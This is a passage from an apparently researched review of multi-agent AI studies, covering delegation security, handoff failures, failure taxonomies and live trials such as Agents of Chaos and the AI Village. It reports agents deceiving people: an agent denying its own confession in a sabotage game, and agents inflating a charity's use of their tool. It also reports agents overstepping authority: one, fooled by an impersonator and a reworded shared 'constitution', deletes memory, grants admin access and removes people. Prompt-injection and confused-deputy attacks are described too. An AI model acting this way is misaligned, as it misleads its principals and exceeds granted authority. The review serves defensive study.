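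A group can therefore be predictable from tests of one agent, provided that the tests reproduce what each agent will see of the others. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that their experiment's design partly explains its success. Their agents had no memory and saw only two numbers about their peers, so the researchers could measure every context that might arise. They also used only one small model, Mistral 7B. The purchasing agent's context, by contrast, contains free text in files, messages and calendar entries, and nobody can list all the combinations. An office can get closer to the experiment's conditions by restricting what its agents pass to each other. If the calendar could hold only "requested", "approved by the finance manager" or "rejected", testers could try every entry.

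*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) examines simulated agents that revise their opinions after hearing from others. It finds that predicting each revision more accurately does not always improve predictions of the group's average opinion. Small errors can spread from agent to agent or cancel out. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, changing the order in which the same roles spoke, with the same fairness instructions, caused large swings in the result because each agent reads what the earlier ones have written. Testers who know every agent's instructions would therefore also need to know the order in which they speak.

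### How much the model matters

Experiments show large differences between models, so context does not fully explain how agents behave in groups. Huang and colleagues gave two agents separate jobs in a simulated warehouse and penalised them for standing idle. When the packing agent ran out of work, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the other agent's job in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini never did. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) likewise reports that different families of models produced markedly different levels of cooperation in a repeated game on a network. Testing one agent's disposition therefore still provides information about the group.

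A better model does not necessarily make a better team. Shen and colleagues repeated their comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 and measured how far teams fell below single agents in ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The newer model almost removed the gap on the first two tasks. On the third, it raised the scores of both single agents and teams by 0.213, so teams still scored lower than single agents by the same amount as before.

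Later models did not continue the improvement. In the sepsis experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues, teams had lower safety scores than single agents by about 1 percentage point for Sonnet 4.6, 5 points for Opus 4.1, 35 for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. The two studies organised their teams differently, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the sepsis problem was still present in three of Opus 4.5's successors. An office that upgrades its model therefore has to test its agents together again, on its own kind of work.

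Most of this evidence comes from Claude models, and much of it from researchers at Anthropic. Shen and colleagues found no similar overall gap for two OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams, which left little room for a fall, and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. It is not yet known whether the scores of current models from other companies fall as much in teams.

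The tasks are also artificial. Researchers designed the sepsis goals so that no program could meet both, and gave the three agents on the server incompatible orders. Arranging conflicts is a sensible way to study rare events, but it doesn't show how often they would otherwise occur. Anthropic found that 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but an office cannot use that figure to estimate how often its own agents would come into conflict.

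## Studies of delegation and of what passes between agents

Agents in an office will rarely be given incompatible orders for one server, but they will hand each other work every day. A handoff passes on permission to act, the purpose of the task and the facts gathered so far, and any of these can change in the process. Software can check a permission exactly, but the purpose and the facts are usually written as ordinary text, which the next agent has to interpret.

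### The confused deputy

The confused deputy problem is named after a compiler, a program that translates code, which Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988. Customers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The university lecture notes *Confused Deputy* explain that the compiler also updated the company's billing file, which customers had no permission to change. When a customer named the billing file for the output, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked whether the compiler could write to that file, but not whether the customer could.

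*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same failure for agents. Let R be the set of permissions, each pairing a user or agent with a resource. The agent is a confused deputy if it uses the resource for the user when

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

An employee who can't open the HR database might ask an agent for everyone's salary. If the agent has access to the database for its administrative work, it may comply. Software can prevent this by limiting the agent to what both it and the employee have permission to do.

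Checking both the user's and the agent's permissions doesn't help when the request comes from a document. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The sub-agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The user may well have permission to make payments too, in which case the check would find nothing wrong.

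Hardy's compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions, whereas an agent receives its instructions, its files and other agents' messages together as text. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues conclude in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Reid and colleagues also describe a variant of the problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission starts a new agent that has it.

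### Passing on less authority

One remedy is to narrow permissions at each handoff. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose that an agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If P₁ is the set of actions open to the first agent, P₂ the set open to the second, and so on, the rule is

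P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃ ⊇ …

The last agent in the chain can then do nothing that the first could not, no matter how long the chain is or how badly the agents behave. Tomašev and colleagues would also restrict which permissions an agent can grant, because an agent that uses a tool well may be a poor judge of who else should have it.

Cryptography can enforce the rule that an agent may pass on no more permissions than it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes credentials that later agents in a chain cannot widen, but notes that a model may still choose what to pass on. An agent that passes on all its permissions obeys the rule without narrowing access.

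Suppose a user lets an assistant pay supplier A up to £500 in total. The assistant passes the job to a bookkeeping agent, which passes it to a payment agent. The bank's software checks each payment against the permission.

| What the payment agent tries to do | Does the check stop it? |
|---|---|
| Pay supplier B £300 | Yes |
| Pay supplier A £700 | Yes |
| Pay supplier A £400 when another payment agent has already paid it £400 | Only if the software tracks the total |
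| Pay supplier A £300 after the user has withdrawn permission | Only if the software checks again at the time of payment |
| Pay supplier A £450 for a false invoice | No |

Narrowing delegated authority does not by itself limit total spending, because the bookkeeping agent could give two payment agents the full £500 each. As with the office's purchasing instances, the limit has to apply to their combined payments. Bounded Agents, one design in the survey, tracks a session's history and budget for this purpose and rejects forbidden combinations of actions.

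The false invoice passes because the payee and the amount are both within the limits. The office can be sure of losing no more than £500 without predicting what its agents will do, but it still depends on them to spend that money properly. It can depend on them less by having software match each invoice to an order and a delivery record. An agent may have written those records too, and the check works only if they are accurate.

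A second agent does not necessarily protect against misuse. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that were falsely told their correct work was wrong. In one task, a finance worker pasted in a line claiming that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88, although the governing records gave 0.92, and asked the agent to delegate the edit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol told a sub-agent to enter 0.88, which it did. The first agent then checked the edit and reported that the file matched the live Treasury figure. The agents were allowed to make the change, and the check established only that the sub-agent had followed its instructions.

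### Identifying the user and the agent

To apply such limits, a bank or other service needs to know which agent is making a request and for whom. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), agents often impersonate their users, so the service can't tell the two apart. The alternative is on-behalf-of access, in which the agent presents a token (a signed digital pass) that identifies both the agent and the user.

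South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, show how to build this on existing standards. OAuth 2.0 already lets people give one online service limited access to their data on another, such as letting a calendar read an airline itinerary. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. The proposed system uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary login.
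- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent can do and when the permission expires.

The same information can go into a W3C Verifiable Credential, a standard format for signed claims that a service can check without always relying on one central provider. This can protect privacy, because an OpenID provider could otherwise track which services a user's agents visit.

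South and colleagues distinguish permission to use a resource, such as one bank account, from permission to do a task, such as settling the cleaning bill. Ordinary software can enforce the first because someone can list the resources. The second is harder to enforce because a task can involve many different actions. They therefore suggest that users describe the limits they want in plain English, have a language model turn the description into formal rules, and approve the result.

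Agents could do the same with each other. In one example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for data and describes what its user allows. The accounting agent replies with its exact interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of the 2025 transactions, and the user or the first agent approves it. South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misread the description and that the user may miss the mistake. They leave it to future work to test how reliably models interpret such descriptions.

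These standards are harder to apply to long delegation chains. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that traditional systems are designed for fixed parties and permissions, whereas agents can delegate repeatedly while they work. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) therefore requires cryptographic proof at every step that the authority came from a human. In the payment example, the bank could then trace the payment agent's authority back through the bookkeeping agent and the assistant to the user.

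Such proof would also help people who deal with a company's agents. Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be responsible for what its agent does if an outsider could reasonably believe that the company had authorised it. South and colleagues suggest that verifiable delegation would reduce the need for this doctrine, because outsiders could check an agent's authority directly. Such a check would not show whether the agent was using that authority well.

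### Withdrawing authority

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a delegation credential that expires at a set time and that the user can cancel earlier. Suppose the credential expires at 1 pm, but the user cancels it at noon after discovering that supplier A has sent a false invoice. A bank that checks the credential's status before every payment will refuse further payments immediately, but one that checks only the expiry time could accept them for another hour. More frequent checks or shorter permissions reduce this gap, but they also slow the work down.

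Reid and colleagues say that a change of permission during a task must also interrupt agents that have already started. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling permissions automatically throughout a chain of delegation if an agent's reputation score drops suddenly or monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour. Cancellation by the user works however the agents behave, but automatic cancellation depends on recognising bad behaviour in time.

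An agent may hold the same permission from more than one person. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that records delegations as a graph. A shared agent keeps its access after one link is removed, as long as another independent path still authorises it. The office manager could stop using the payment agent without disabling it for the finance manager. But to stop all payments to supplier A, the office would have to find and remove every path that authorises them.

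Cancelling a permission does not stop the agent that held it, so the payment agent might keep running after the user closes the assistant. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown signal that passes down the chain, a time limit for every sub-agent, and a cap on how many can run at once. The time limit and the cap still help if the signal fails. A leftover agent with no valid payment permission can't pay anyone, but it may still be able to edit shared files until its time runs out.

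### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

An agent can stay within its permissions and still misunderstand the task. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the instructions that a subordinate follows without thinking. They argue that current models comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule, so small misunderstandings could pass quickly down a long chain of delegation. They propose that agents question requests that seem harmless but are ambiguous in context, though they did not test this.

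In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how a firm requirement can weaken in a handoff. In each run, a reviewing agent with the full record identified a condition that had to be met before an action could go ahead, such as a security review before the company shared a document. A model then wrote a handoff note, and another agent chose what to do without seeing the full record. A complete note would include an instruction to stop, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The researchers called a requirement "deactivated" if the note no longer made the action depend on it.

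The study used six model configurations and 1,296 runs. The reviewer had correctly identified the requirement in every run, and the researchers varied how the note handled it.

| Treatment in the handoff note | Requirement deactivated | Next agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left for someone else to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
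| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Shortened over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In the chair order, the request for approval became "chairs approved, Thursday". That entry left out all four parts: the instruction for the purchasing agent to wait, the fact that approval was missing, the finance manager's role as the person who could give it, and what to do until then.

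Sun and colleagues also took 64 handoff notes and ran each twice under different conditions. Without repairs, the next agent chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they restored all four parts, it never did. It chose the forbidden action 7.0% of the time when they omitted only the instruction to stop, and never when they omitted any one of the other parts. An explicit "do not proceed" therefore mattered most for the immediate action, though an agent also needs the other parts to resolve the problem.

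Telling the next agent to check its authorisation cut the rate to 1.6%, even though the notes were just as incomplete. A fresh check can therefore make up for a bad handoff. But a tester who looked only at the final action would miss the problem with the notes, and another agent might later read the same note without checking its authorisation.

The researchers used artificial tasks, decided how each note would handle the requirement, and told the next agent to treat the note as authoritative. The results show how much damage poor handoffs can do, but not how often agents write them in ordinary work.

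### Questions that change on the way

A handoff can also fail because it leaves out information. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. The chatbot sends a booking agent a short request that omits the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class ticket from the wrong city. A structured handoff would have had fields for both details, and the empty fields would have prompted the agent to ask.

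Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, measured how delegation affected web searches. In one setup, a single agent searched for several facts, such as the publication dates of five books. In the other, an orchestrator on the same model had to delegate the searches to sub-agents, each of which returned only its final answer. The table averages results across four models and four kinds of question, and separates facts from before and after the models' training cutoff.

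| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that had to delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that could choose whether to delegate | 74% | 64% |

Delegation did the most damage when the orchestrator knew little about the subject. One orchestrator did not recognise *The Calamity Club* as the title of a new book and told its sub-agent to find a film with that name. Another sub-agent could not open a website but did not report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. In a third case, the sub-agent answered that the book was published in 2016, but the orchestrator decided from memory that it dated from 2022 and rejected the answer.

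Asking sub-agents to report failures brought only limited improvement. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may delegate better. Still, the sub-agents had the same underlying abilities as the single agent, so testing them with clear questions would not have predicted the fall in accuracy. Tests need to include the questions the orchestrator writes.

The choice of model for a sub-agent can also affect security. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) examined a security failure that occurred when agents read tampered documents. It tested two commercial coding tools in 180 runs each. One tool had no failures and the other had one when the sub-agent was as capable as the orchestrator, but they had 20 and 44 when the sub-agent was weaker. An office that tests only its main agent could miss this risk if it uses a cheaper model for routine reading.

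### Small errors in a shared document

Agents often hand over a file as well as a message. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how well documents survive repeated editing by language models. It uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, programming and music notation, and pairs each edit with one that should undo it. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original.

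Each model did ten such pairs, or 20 edits, starting a new session each time. This resembles a file passing through a chain of agents that do not share a conversation. The researchers then compared the final document with the original, giving more weight to changes that mattered. The best three of the 19 models scored between 71.5% and 80.9%, an average loss of about 25%. The average loss across all 19 was 50%. Python code was the only kind of document that most models preserved almost perfectly.

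Short tests did not predict how much damage the models would eventually do or how large the gap between them would be. After the first pair of edits, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 91.5% and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1%. If every later pair had lowered the scores by the same proportion, the models would have ended at about 41% and 39%. They ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

The researchers also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which lowered their final scores by six points on average. The set-up was basic, though, and a better one might have helped. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the size of the loss may be out of date. With any model, an office can limit such damage by keeping the original, showing a reviewer exactly what changed, and locking parts of the file that an agent has no reason to edit.

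### A wrong first answer

Mistakes in a handoff would matter less if later agents reliably corrected them. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested this with a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence. The "plan" was a first answer to a multiple-choice question, which the other two agents could keep or change. Barrak tried eight combinations of three models and found that the planner's error rate was the best predictor of failure.

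The results for 263 exam-style questions from AGIEval show how much the later agents made up for a bad start. Each row combines all the pipelines with the same planner.

| Planner | Answers | Wrong after the planner | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 526 | 213 (40%) | 84 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 789 | 106 (13%) | 87 (11%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 58 (7%) | 57 (7%) |

Barrak reports that executors and critics repaired between about 1% and 10% of cases, depending on the model. These percentages are shares of all the questions, including those the planner had already answered correctly. Reid and colleagues conclude from them that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, but those agents reduced GPT-4o's 213 errors by 129, or about 61%. They reduced Gemini's 58 errors by only one. Gemini may have failed mainly on questions that the other models also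 found hard, or the other models may have been too ready to accept its answers. A checker that works well on a weak agent may therefore be of little use on a strong one.

Barrak also found that passing answers in a fixed, checked format sometimes improved accuracy greatly. On programming questions, a pipeline of three Claude agents rose from 61% to 98%. Most of this gain can't have come from better handoffs, because Claude's first answers in the structured version were already 96% correct before any handoff, compared with 54% when Claude answered alone. The new format probably changed how the model answered or how the software read its answers. On a set of logic questions, the format made little difference to most pipelines.

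Multiple-choice questions are also unusually easy to check, since each has one known answer. In the office, every agent might do its assigned part correctly and the result might still not be what the user asked for. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the final output with the original task, as well as checking each agent's part.

### Ideas that spread between agents

An error or a bad habit can also spread between agents that never hand each other a task. One agent writes it in a shared file and others pick it up, as happened with the invented contact list in the AI Village. A simple model shows when this is likely to grow. Suppose n agents read what one agent writes, and each adopts the idea and repeats it with probability p. The average number of new agents that each one influences is then

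r = n × p

If r is below 1, the idea tends to die out; if it is above 1, the idea can spread until few unaffected agents remain. With p = 0.1, an idea in a message to five agents gives r = 0.5, while the same idea in a file that 30 agents read gives r = 3. Testing one agent can help estimate p, but n depends on how the organisation arranges its files and messages.

In early experiments, Anderson, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied how misaligned ideas and behaviours spread between agents and found the risk easy to mitigate at present. Anderson cautions that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. Researchers have to choose which ideas to introduce, and these may catch on less easily than ideas that emerge and survive in a real group.

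Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) studied a less visible way agents influence each other, through subliminal associations. Text can carry these associations without stating them, so a message may look harmless to a person or pass a filter. Anderson considers this kind of influence much harder to filter or monitor.

Reid and colleagues recommend labelling shared files with their origin, which would help agents distinguish a verified fact from another agent's guess. Labels would help less against an influence that contains no false statement to verify. Limiting how many agents read the same material could slow both kinds of spread, because it reduces n without anyone having to recognise the idea that is spreading. But agents would also miss useful information and corrections from each other.

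## Failure records and live trials

Handoff experiments usually start with a known error and follow it forward. Researchers who study failure records start with a run that went wrong and trace it back to the error that caused it. Others run live trials, letting agents work for days or weeks and recording what happens. Both failure records and live trials reveal failures that nobody would have thought to design an experiment for, but neither measures well how common those failures are.

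### What failed runs have in common

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read more than 200 traces, the logs of what agents wrote and did. These came from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building teams of agents. They counted a run as a failure if the team did not achieve its task. They derived their failure categories from the traces instead of fixing them beforehand, and identified 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares by category from an early version of the study.

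| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Guessing instead of asking, drifting off the task, reasoning towards one action and taking another |
| Checking the result | 21% | Stopping too early, confirming a wrong result |

Three people independently labelled 15 traces. Their agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for agreement by chance:

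κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would make two coders agree half the time, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. People who share these definitions can therefore apply them consistently, but another team might have written different ones.

The middle row suggests that more than one failure in three was miscoordination, but a single agent can produce some of the failures in that group, such as reasoning towards one action and taking another. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied the same categories to 310 runs in which a single agent diagnosed faults in a computing system. With one of the three models, Moonshot's Kimi K2, this mismatch appeared in 92% of failed runs. *ToMAS* (2026) searched a larger public collection of 1,642 traces, labelled with the same 14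 types, for clear cases that depended on one agent's understanding of its partner's situation. It coded 217 traces with a "misalignment between agents" label from one framework alone, and kept 39 cases in total. The filter was strict because the cases were for writing test questions, so it probably discarded some real misunderstandings too.

The records also omit failures that would matter to the office with its file store. The traces contain conversations and tool calls, but not the changing state of shared data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 traces from the public collection for a fault caused by colliding reads and writes between agents, and found none. The conditions for such a collision did not arise in those traces, so the result is not evidence that collisions are rare.

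Other researchers have drawn the categories differently. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists 65 types of failure, partly taken from problems that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. By its own mapping, 63% of the GitHub cases had no counterpart among the 14 types. That comparison depended on the method, since judging 50 cases individually gave the same result as the mapping in only 36. Human coders also miss failures. *MASIF* (2026) had a language model label traces and two people check 45 of them. Together, the two people found 21 further failures, only five of which both had spotted. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that annotators can also reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure if they have different ideas of what the agents should have done.

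A fault that appears in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show which of the faults it identifies also occur in successful runs. Sebin and colleagues compared failed and successful runs, and found repeated steps in over 90% of Kimi K2's successful ones. Checking a reading twice is often sensible when a system is recovering from a fault. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, however, wrongly confirmed results much more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

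The same researchers report that, in earlier tests, rewriting prompts had improved performance by at most about 16%, while structural changes, such as adding software that decides when a run should end, had improved it by up to 53%. These are best cases from separate tests, so the exact difference means little, but they suggest that changing the system around an agent can be easier than correcting its behavior through prompts.

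### Agents with different principals

Cemri and colleagues mostly read traces from teams of agents that shared one goal and ran on models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in a different setting. Each agent had its own principal, private documents and tools, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers derived 20 types of failure from more than 2,500 runs.

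Agents often failed to contact a peer that had what they needed. Whether they contacted one depended mainly on whether the task mentioned the missing document. In one legal case, an agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although it had never asked the agent in its directory that held the report. Someone who read only the final document could not have told whether this was a mistake or a lie.

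The researchers found no run in which an agent went back to the source to check a peer's factual claim. But some agents had no means of checking. In one group of scenarios, only one agent could browse the web. Software also did much of the labelling and may have missed a few checks. Claims were checked where the procedure required it, for instance where a program compared two sets of results and rejected them if they differed.

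A system test that checks only outcomes can miss bad conduct. In a dispute over a service failure, a client's agent and a vendor's agent agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent scored only 4 out of 10 for conduct, because it had revealed confidential information about what caused the failure.

Two other scenarios show why enforced rules matter when agents are unreliable. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the mark was not binding and the release agent shipped the package anyway. In a sealed-bid auction, the software always awarded the sale to the highest authorised bid, so the deceptive agents gained nothing and no one had to predict which agents would deceive. Shekkizhar and colleagues make no claim about how often any of these failures happens because they could not fully separate each model's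 effects from those of the software around it.

### Two weeks with six agents

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory files and shell access, which let them run commands on their own machines. Each agent had an owner. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The set-up was deliberately loose. It let several people use one agent, which the makers of the agents' software, OpenClaw, advise against, and it let the agents rewrite their own instructions.

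In one attack, a researcher changed their display name to "Chris", the name of the person who owned an agent called Ash, and asked for privileged actions. Ash detected that the account's ID number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt and treated the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted its memory files, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access.

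Ash ran on the same model and the impostor used the same name both times, so a test in the first channel would have wrongly predicted Ash's behavior in the second. The impostor's ID number differed from the owner's in both channels. Software that compared the two numbers before passing on a privileged request would have stopped the attack, whatever Ash remembered.

Another researcher attacked through a shared file. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and store a link to it in memory, but the document stayed on a site where the researcher could edit it. Later the researcher added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which agents were supposed to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time when told to follow the document. After each refusal the researcher reworded the rule, and in the end Ash complied in every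 case. It sent manipulative emails to another agent and removed people from the server because they were on a false list of banned members. It also shared the link with other agents without any instruction to do so from the researcher or in the document.

A refusal rate of 50% offers little protection against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 97% of the time, even without rewording. Freezing the document after the owner approved it would have removed the opportunity.

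The agents also behaved well in several cases. An agent called Jarvis had forwarded emails containing its owner's bank details to a stranger. When the same stranger asked it to "correct" the account number by editing the mail server's files, it refused, although it had access to those files and the stranger gave several arguments. Another agent rejected more than 14 different attempts to disguise harmful requests as system commands.

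In one case, contact between agents seems to have helped. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file and show the contents of a folder. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. But Shapira and colleagues found no trace of this policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

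Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. They were right, but they checked by asking that account, which an impostor would have controlled. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. If the warning had been genuine, they would have rejected it just as confidently using the same procedure.

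The study describes eleven harmful or risky cases and five in which the attack failed, but these numbers can't serve as a failure rate. The researchers wanted to show what could happen, chose representative cases and did not record every failed attempt. For example, several of them tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

### The contact list that never existed

Shared files can mislead agents without any attacker, as the invented contact list did in the AI Village. AI Digest, a research project, runs the Village and gives each agent its own computer and memory. In mid-2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. By the time of the contact list, four agents were working on this: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

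The table follows the account of the episode in AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. The last column is an interpretation of how each step made the list look more real.

| What happened | What then existed | What an agent could conclude from it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Sonnet to look it up | A claim by one agent | A colleague knows of a list |
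| Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file | An empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" | Somebody exported the list and its contents have gone missing |
| The agents searched for the contents | Messages and memory notes about the search | Several colleagues believe in the list |
| Opus tried to "rebuild" the list from its mailbox | A list of real addresses, belonging to the agents and the helpdesk | Part of the list is back |

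Normally a file called "Export-93" would be good evidence of a list with 93 names, because people rarely create one without the other. In general, evidence E supports a claim H to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Here Sonnet created the file because o3 had mentioned it, and would probably have done so whether or not the list existed. The ratio was therefore close to 1, and the file added almost no evidence beyond o3's claim. An agent that found the file without knowing its history could not tell this. The notes about the search had the same flaw because they all derived from o3's claim.

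According to AI Digest's timeline, the false belief had spread through the agents' memories before humans corrected it. Each agent therefore had to weigh a correction in the chat against a file, other agents' messages and its own notes. The agents gave up after four days, and the event went ahead on 18 June with 23 people.

Using models from three companies did not prevent the mistake from spreading. The mix may have made it less likely that all four agents would invent the same list, since o3 was unusually prone to invention. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how o3 made up a name and password as placeholders when it got stuck opening a Twitter account. The other agents invented less but tended to accept such details without checking them and save them. In their review of 2025, the AI Village organisers blame sycophantic agreement for spreading belief in the list to every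 agent, and add that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, has not shown o3's habit of inventing resources.

Nobody ran the same project with a single agent for comparison. Even alone, o3 might have spent days looking for something it had invented, but the other three agents would have had no reason to start looking.

### The Village in 2026

The Village has since grown to 27 agents, which work eight hours a day. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, calls it a field site rather than a controlled experiment. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent writes a shorter version and works from that. The shorter version tends to preserve the agent's conclusions better than the doubts that went with them.

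In their campaign against poverty, the agents recorded a request that nobody had approved as a success, as happened with the office's chairs, and then exaggerated it. They built a website that checks which benefits a person can claim and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automated. The agents treated the reply as a sign that their tool was useful and saved that to memory to mention in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

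Written records did not always settle disputes either. In a game where some agents secretly had to sabotage a shared program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. When another agent produced the timestamped logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the chat, and some of them began to doubt the logs. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. The game shows that agents can give way like this even when the correct record is available to everyone, while controlled tests of conformity measure how often they do.

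At another point in the game, the agents voted out a colleague that had suffered a technical fault. When an administrator confirmed the fault the next day, the agents acknowledged it but let the vote stand. One recorded in its memory that the colleague had falsely claimed to have a problem. Kozobarich writes that Village agents usually accept human corrections, and that problems arise when a correction contradicts the group's own history. An office that relies on a manager's corrections would therefore benefit from correcting the files as well as the agents. For important actions, such as cancelling an order, it needs a control that works even if the agents disagree.

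### How much of it the humans steered

Live trials rarely show agents acting entirely alone. The Village's chat was open to visitors, who offered to make phone calls, corrected mistakes and sometimes played tricks. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a visitor who told an agent it was vital to remember a line by Yeats. The agent saved the line with a note to keep it in memory, apparently only because the visitor had asked.

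Even the people running a trial can misjudge whether agents are sustaining an exchange by themselves. Shapira and colleagues saw two agents replying to each other, apparently endlessly, and the owner shut one down in alarm. A user had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. When the researchers later told two agents to respond to each other's messages, the agents did so for about an hour before stopping by themselves. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions in the study as a whole.

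The uncertainty is greatest on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. Early posts included an invented religion called "Crustafarianism". *Let There Be Claws* (2026), an analysis of the site's network, concludes that public posts alone can't show how much of this activity came from the agents and how much from people prompting them, which limits what the posts can tell us about how agents behave in large numbers. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), a study of human influence on the site, also cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent there.

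Ash's posts illustrate the difficulty. After a researcher confided a password to Ash and then pressed it to delete the email, Ash wrote a long account on Moltbook. Its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, but a reader could have mistaken the post for a spontaneous confession. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had given it freely. An investigator would need the owners' instructions and the agents' private logs to work out what the agents contributed to that exchange, and Moltbook's public pages contain neither.

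## Investigations of two incidents in 2026

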